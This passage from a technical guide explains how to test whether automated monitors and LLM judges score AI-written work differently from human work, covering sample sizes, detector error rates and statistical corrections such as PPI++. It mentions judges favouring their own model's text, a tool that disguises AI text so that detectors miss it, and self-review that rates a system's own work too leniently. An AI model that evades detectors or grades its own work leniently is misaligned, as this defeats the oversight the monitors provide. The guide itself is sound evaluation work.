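| Does the monitor rank worse AI items above better human ones? | Matched pairs with reference judgments | Its error rate when the human item is better, compared with when the AI item is |
| Does its score follow quality in the same way for both sources? | Separately scored items across the quality range | The offset b2, the change of slope b3 and the AI slope b1 + b3 |
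| Does an LLM judge favour its own model's work? | A grid in which every model judges every model's work | Average share or score for its own work minus that for other models' work |
| Does the stated author affect the score? | The same item with true and false labels | The difference in scores between the labels |

A grid can separate a judge's preference for its own text from a general taste for AI text, as in the re-analysis of Laurito and colleagues' data, but only if the judge's own text doesn't also differ in some other way that could explain the preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* also examines an earlier grid, in which four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a document collection and one written by a model. The bias towards the model-written passage was 14.8 points stronger when the answering model had written it. But a model's own passage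 also repeats claims the model would make anyway, so the grid cannot distinguish a preference for its own text from a preference for text that matches those claims.

Swapping the labels isolates the effect of the stated author, and removing them shows the direction of that effect. In Haverals and Martin's first experiment, people's choices without labels fell about halfway between those with correct labels and those with swapped labels, so correct and swapped labels shifted choices by about the same amount in opposite directions.

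Chae and colleagues tested the effects of labels and true authorship together. They paired each judge's own selections with selections by other models that the judge had scored within 0.25 points overall and within one point on every criterion. Each of the ten judges scored both selections in 40 pairs under both labels, three times, for a total of 4,800 evaluations. The true author made almost no difference to the scores, which suggests that the matching worked. But because the pairs were matched on the judge's own scores, this part of the study could not have detected a judge's existing preference for its own work. If a judge overrated its own selections by a point, they would have been paired with better selections by other models.

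### How many items and how many models

The sample size for each error rate is the number of pairs of that kind, not the total. In the worked audit, the 60% error rate came from the 120 pairs, out of 200, in which the human item was better. To have an 80% chance of showing that a true error rate of 60% is worse than a coin toss, a developer needs about 194 such pairs. With 120, the chance is about 59%. If human items are better in only a tenth of all pairs, the developer would need about 1,940 pairs in total, or would have to seek out better human work.

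The table shows how the chance of detecting DIF with a likelihood-ratio test depended on sample size in Paek's simulations. Each simulated exam had 41 questions and between 100 and 500 people in each group. The gap is the average difference between the groups' chances of answering correctly at the same ability. For non-uniform DIF, the size of the difference is averaged regardless of which group has the advantage.

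| Difference between groups | 100 per group | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, gap of 5.6 points | 17% | 30% | 39% | 46% | 55% |
| Uniform, gap of 10 points | 39% | 65% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Non-uniform, gap of 5.2 points | 16% | 28% | 36% | 50% | 58% |
| Non-uniform, gap of 8 points | 32% | 54% | 71% | 84% | 89% |

Testing a pass/fail monitor on 100 items from each source would therefore miss most moderate biases. A monitor that gives detailed scores may need fewer items, because each score provides more information. These figures depend on Paek's simulated questions and groups, but a developer can run a similar simulation with realistic monitor scores.

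Widening the range of quality can make a slope estimate more precise than adding items does. Suppose AI scores scatter around their line with a standard deviation of 1, and the true AI slope is −0.2. With 100 AI items whose quality has a standard deviation of 2, the 95% interval for the slope would be about −0.3 to −0.1, which is clear evidence of reversal. If the standard deviation of quality were only 0.5, the interval would be about −0.6 to 0.2, and it would take 1,600 items with the same spread of quality to make it as narrow as the first.

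In a grid, adding models can help more than adding trials. Each judge has its own quirks in how it responds to each generator's text, and repeating the same comparisons does not average them out. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* gives the standard error of the own-model preference as

standard error = √[(σ² + p(1 − p)/n) ÷ (k − 1)]

where σ is the size of these quirks, p is the average share of choices that go to AI text, n is the number of trials for each combination of judge and generator, and k is the number of models. More trials shrink only the term with n, while more models shrink the whole expression. With σ at 0.037 and p at 0.7, five models and 200 trials per combination have a 66% chance of detecting a preference of five percentage points. Raising the number of trials to 3,000 increases this to 85%. Using eight models with 200 trials each gives 86%, and takes 12,800 trials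 in total instead of 75,000.

A very small grid may have too few possible arrangements to give a significant result. In the permutation test for an own-model preference, five models have 120 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.008. Four models have 24, for a minimum of 0.042, and three have six, for a minimum of 0.17.

### Common false alarms

Treating every trial as independent evidence can make chance variation look like bias. When *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* analysed individual choices instead of combinations of judge and generator, the own-model preference was 3.9 standard errors above zero, which would normally be very strong evidence. But for products and films, results varied between combinations about four to seven times as much as random choices would explain. The permutation test, which allows for this variation, found no significant preference. The same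 problem arises when a developer scores 20 essays ten times each and analyses the results as if they came from 200 essays.

Refusals and invalid answers can also change a result. In three runs of the same comparison, GPT-3.5 gave 22, 94 and 142 invalid answers out of 500. Among its valid answers, it chose GPT-4's film summaries over human ones 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. Some of the difference between runs may come from which items it failed to judge. A developer should report invalid answers by source and check whether the conclusion holds both when all of them are counted in favor of the AI and when all are counted in favor of the humans.

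Testing many monitors or criteria is likely to produce false alarms by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a developer has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing is biased. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* notes that when a check flags only about 5% of exam questions, a sizeable share of those flags could be false. A stricter threshold would remove some false alarms but miss more real biases. Retesting the flagged monitors on new items is a better way to tell which biases are real.

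In very large samples, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. *An Adjustment for Sample Size in DIF Analysis* suggests scaling results to a standard sample of 100, at which a shift of about 0.55 in log-odds can be significant. With a shift of that size, a monitor that passes half of human items would pass about 63% of equally good AI items. But requiring a minimum difference can also make a rule miss real bias. Zwick found that the C rule, which ETS uses to flag the most serious DIF, often had a low detection rate even in large samples. Before choosing a rule, a developer can simulate a monitor with a known bias and check how often the rule detects the bias.

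The most common mistake is still to confuse a difference in quality between the sources with bias. In real peer review, most of the apparent favouritism towards AI-assisted papers disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Matched pairs can have a similar problem if the human items win narrowly and the AI items win by a wide margin. Even an unbiased monitor would then make more mistakes on the pairs where the human item is better, because those pairs are closer. To rule this out, the developer can ask the experts how much better the winning item is and compare error rates only between pairs with similar gaps.

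## Correcting scores and testing monitors in live use

In live use, an item's source is often unknown, and many items combine human and AI work. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of the webpages in a large public web archive in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited.

### When a detector assigns the source

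One workaround is to let an AI-writing detector label each item as AI or human, then compare the monitor's average scores for the two groups. The detector's mistakes put some items in the wrong group, which usually makes the gap look smaller:

observed gap = true gap × (PPV + NPV − 1)

PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of items labelled AI that really are AI. NPV (negative predictive value) is the share of items labelled human that really are human. Suppose PPV is 0.9, NPV is 0.8, and the monitor gives AI essays an average score of 6 and human essays an average of 5. The essays labelled AI then average 5.9 (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5), and those labelled human average 5.2 (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 5). The measured gap is 0.7, while the true gap is 1.0. Dividing the measured gap by PPV + NPV − 1, which is also 0.7 here, recovers the true gap.

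PPV and NPV depend on both the detector and how common AI work is. If a detector catches 90% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, a gap of 1.0 appears as 0.85 when half of the essays are AI-written, but as 0.48 when one in twenty is.

The formula also assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's scores, which is doubtful if both respond to the same features of style. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found that two commercial detectors gave higher scores to abstracts with more long words and academic vocabulary. e-rater also measures average word length. The correlations come from human abstracts and AI rewrites combined, so they do not prove that the detectors wrongly flag people who use long words. But if the detectors do, the comparison could show a gap that does not exist.

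For example, suppose 100 human and 100 AI essays both average 5 on the monitor. The detector wrongly flags ten human essays that use long words and average 7, and it misses ten plainly written AI essays that average 3. The essays labelled AI now average 5.4 and those labelled human average 4.6, a false gap of 0.8. PPV and NPV are both 0.9, so the correction divides this gap by PPV + NPV − 1, which is also 0.8, and increases it to 1.0.

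Deliberate evasion could cause the same problem. When Karr and colleagues ran AI rewrites through Undetectable AI, a tool that disguises AI text, the two detectors missed at least 96% of them. The disguised texts also had fewer long words, so a monitor that rewards long words would probably score them lower than other AI text.

### How accurate current detectors are

The best commercial detectors now make few mistakes on long, unedited text. The research group Epoch AI tested three of them on human writing, plain AI text and AI text imitating a particular author. According to the news site The Decoder, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19. None of the three missed more than 0.7% of the plain AI text, but all did worse on the imitations. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human and 200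 AI texts. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that Originality.ai also tended to flag human text in its tests.

No false alarms in 495 passages is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or 60 false accusations in 10,000 human essays. Results also vary with the detector and the kind of text:

| Test | Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed |
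|---|---|---|---|
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–2015 | Pangram | 0% | 2.6% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 15.7% |
| *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, essays from before ChatGPT | Pangram, "AI" label | 0.0–0.1% | unknown |
| | GPTZero, "AI" label with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | unknown |
| Visokay and colleagues, webpages from before 2022 | Pangram 4 | 0.01% | 29% (non-English test texts) |
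| | Pangram's open model | 4.5% (pages only in English) | 64% (the same non-English texts) |

Visokay and colleagues set the open model's cutoff to flag 1% of human text on a benchmark. At that cutoff, the model flagged 4.5% of old English pages and 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language. A developer should therefore measure false alarms on the kind of text the monitor will score. Text from before ChatGPT is useful for this because people wrote nearly all of it.

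Free detectors can be much worse. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago brief, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. Chicago Booth reports that the commercial tools in the same research lost accuracy on passages of fewer than 50 words.

Checking several pieces of work by each person increases the risk that a person will be falsely flagged. In the admissions study, Pangram wrongly labeled 1.4% to 2.8% of essays from before ChatGPT as "AI" or "mixed". But each applicant submitted about five essays, so 6.3% to 11.9% of applicants had at least one essay falsely flagged.

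A second detector helps less than expected from its accuracy if it misses the same texts as the first. Visokay and colleagues' two open detectors made unrelated mistakes on human-written pages, but their misses on AI text had a correlation of 0.27 on one benchmark. Requiring both to flag a text would greatly reduce false alarms, but a text that passes both could still be AI-written.

### Work that a person wrote and an AI edited

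Detectors often flag human work that AI has only revised. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the revised abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The prompt allowed more than grammar corrections, so detectors may flag lightly proofread work less often. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) makes a related point about peer review.

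The choice of detector can decide which group a co-written text falls into. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors on essays and scientific texts that people had written with language models, with the models typically producing about three-quarters of the words. Pangram's open model flagged 94% of the texts, while Binoculars flagged 34%. A developer who used each detector in turn to sort texts into "AI" and "human" before comparing their scores would be comparing different groups each time.

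It is better to treat edited work as a separate group, identified from drafts, revision histories or writers' own statements. To measure the effect of editing directly, the developer can also have an AI edit some human essays, then have blinded experts and the monitor score both versions. If editing raises the monitor's score by 0.8 points and the experts' by 0.3, the monitor overstates the improvement by 0.5 points.

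### Correcting averages from a human-checked sample

If the source is known, a developer can estimate the correct average for each source without having people score everything. People score a random sample, and the developer uses their scores to correct the monitor's average:

corrected mean = monitor's mean on all items + mean of (human score − monitor's score) on the sample

In this invented example, a monitor scores 1,000 AI essays and 1,000 human essays, and experts check 50 of each.

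| | AI essays | Human essays |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's mean, all 1,000 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Monitor's mean, 50 checked | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Experts' mean, 50 checked | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Correction | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| Corrected mean | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The monitor scores AI essays 0.8 points above human essays on average, but after correction they are 0.7 points below. The correction has to be separate for each source, because a single correction for all the essays would subtract 0.55 points from both averages and leave the AI lead at 0.8.

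If the difference between the experts' and the monitor's scores has a standard deviation of one point within each source, the 95% interval for this estimate of the AI deficit is about 0.3 to 1.1 points. Scoring more essays with the monitor would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 checked essays.

This method is called prediction-powered inference. A common refinement, PPI++, gives the monitor's scores less weight when they predict the human scores poorly:

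corrected mean = human mean on the sample + λ × (monitor's mean on all items − monitor's mean on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 uses only the human scores.

The method assumes that the checked items are a random sample from each source. If teachers check only the essays that students complain about, the correction will mostly reflect essays with unfairly low marks. The human scores must also measure the target property, because the method will reproduce any prejudice the experts share. It corrects the average for a group but not the scores of individual essays, so a school can use it to learn whether AI essays are better on average but not to decide which student should pass.

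### Results for LLM judges

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested the method on conversations from Chatbot Arena in which people had chosen between Claude Opus 4 and another model. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same conversations. The researchers repeatedly kept the human verdicts for only a random 10% of conversations and calculated a 90% confidence interval for Claude's win rate. In three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, intervals from the raw judge verdicts never contained the true rate. Intervals from PPI++ contained it about as often as intended, 90% of the time, in all six.

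But the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, because only 40 to 50 conversations in each test had human verdicts. Claude's true win rates were between 45% and 52%, so intervals this wide would rarely show which model people preferred.

A judge's scores can still need correction even when they agree closely with people's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between groups that did not really differ. For rating scales, false findings from raw judge scores were most common when standard measures of agreement were between about 0.8 and 0.9. A judge with a small consistent bias and little random error can agree closely with people, and a large sample then makes the bias look like a real difference. For pass/fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings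 about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-checked items in each group and does not report corrected results with fewer than 15. Developers should also choose the judge and its prompt using other items, because a prompt tuned on the checked items will look more accurate than it is. The judge saves human work only if its scores follow theirs closely enough:

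effective sample size = n ÷ [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

Here n is the number of checked items, N is the total, and ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores. With 30 checked items out of 1,000, the sample is as informative as about 49 human scores if ρ² is 0.4, and about 37 if ρ² is 0.2. Arawjo considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use. The correlation should be calculated separately for human and AI items, because a judge can rank human stories well and still add nothing to the human scores for AI stories. This happens when it gives every AI story the same score, as Tutone and colleagues' judge did for creativity.

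Researchers have extended the method beyond simple averages. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search engines, where people label individual documents but the quality metric covers the whole list of results for a query.

### Why one correction does not fit every source

For pass/fail verdicts, a developer can instead measure the judge's error rates and solve for the true pass rate:

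true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ J, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of good items the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad items it rejects. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) supports corrections of this kind and finds them robust when the test items differ from the checked ones, provided an assumption about the judge holds. The judge's error rates must depend only on whether an answer is correct, not on who wrote it (Fiedler, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026), so the assumption fails when the signal inverts.

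Fiedler shows that a shared correction can fail badly. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
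| The same formula, with separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, with separate corrections | +14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse and gave a confident result in the wrong direction. J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any mistake by about 11, so this formula gave a useless interval even with separate corrections. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead. When a judge is this poor for one source, a developer should rely on the human scores or find another judge.

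A gap in J is a useful warning, but a small gap does not make a shared correction safe. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the gap included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

### What each remedy can repair

Subtracting a constant from AI scores corrects a pure offset but not a difference in slope. If human essays of quality T score 1 + 0.8T and AI essays score 3 + 0.8T, subtracting two points from every AI score makes the two scales match. If AI essays instead score 5 + 0.2T, subtracting one point gives the right score at quality 5, but an essay of quality 0 gets 4 instead of 1, and one of quality 10 gets 6 instead of 9. The developer could stretch the AI scores to match the human scale, but that would also make their random errors four times as large.

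No cutoff works for a slope reversal, because worse AI essays get higher scores. In principle, a developer could reverse the scores of AI items, but if a detector mislabelled a human essay as AI, that essay's score would be reversed too. Writers could also game the correction. If a filter for scientific papers gave AI-assisted work higher scores for simple prose, authors could raise their scores by simplifying their sentences without improving the research.

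It is safer to drop the reversed feature or replace it with a more direct measure of quality, then refit the monitor. For a scientific paper, the monitor might check whether the data support the claims instead of measuring sentence complexity. Related features may need to be dropped too, since Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal for several aspects of style. These changes may make the monitor less accurate on human work, where the old feature was useful.

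Other remedies work only for particular causes:

| Remedy | What it can repair | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs for human and AI items | An offset, if each item's source is known | A slope reversal |
| Rewriting all items in one style | Bias caused by style | Bias caused by content |
| Training on good and bad work from both sources | A learned link between source and quality, including a slope reversal | Errors on unfamiliar generators |
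| A panel of judges from several model families | Part of each judge's preference for its own family | A preference that all the judges share |

Separate cutoffs for AI and human work suit settings where records reliably show the source, such as a log of which code changes an agent made. If a detector with a PPV of 0.9 assigns the source instead, one in ten items held to the AI cutoff will be human work.

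Rewriting the text reduced some judges' apparent self-preference, but it can hide real differences in clarity or change the meaning. Training on a mix of human and AI text can address the cause of the bias directly, but when Su, Cardie and Nakov added true AI articles to the training data, their fake-news detectors flagged more true human articles as fake.

Panels of judges do little to correct a general preference for AI text. Suppose three judges from different model families each overrate all AI text by 0.5 points and text from their own family by another 0.3. Their average score for text from one of those families is still 0.6 points too high. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found that, in Laurito and colleagues' data, the shared preference was much larger than any extra preference for a judge's own text.

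### When to repeat the test

A test's results apply only to the monitor, prompt and generators tested. A developer who changes the monitor or its prompt can often rerun the test on items that people have already scored. A new generator requires new items and new human scores, because the monitor may make different mistakes on that generator's work. Chen, Lu and colleagues leave open how well their corrections work when the items change after the human check.

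The mix of items can also change without the developer doing anything. In the admissions study, the share of essays that GPTZero labelled AI-written with high confidence rose from 9.0% in 2023 to 29.4% in 2025. PPV and NPV change with that share, so a correction based on the 2023 figures would have been wrong by 2025 even if the detector had stayed the same.

Regular checks should therefore include a random sample of recent items from each source, both passed and flagged, because checking only flagged items would never reveal what the monitor missed. But small samples detect only large changes. If the difference between human and monitor scores has a standard deviation of one point, comparing 30 items from one month with 30 from another has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.7 points. With 120 items in each period, the detectable change falls to about 0.4 points.

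A system that reviews its own work also needs testing on its own new output, because fixed examples can make it look like a more reliable monitor than it is. The developer should have the system produce new work, ask for the review at the same point in the conversation as in live use, and compare the ratings with program tests or blinded human judgments. If the ratings are too lenient, the developer can move the work into a new conversation for review, a relatively easy change that Khullar and colleagues suggest. The developer can then repeat the test on the new setup before using its ratings to approve anything.
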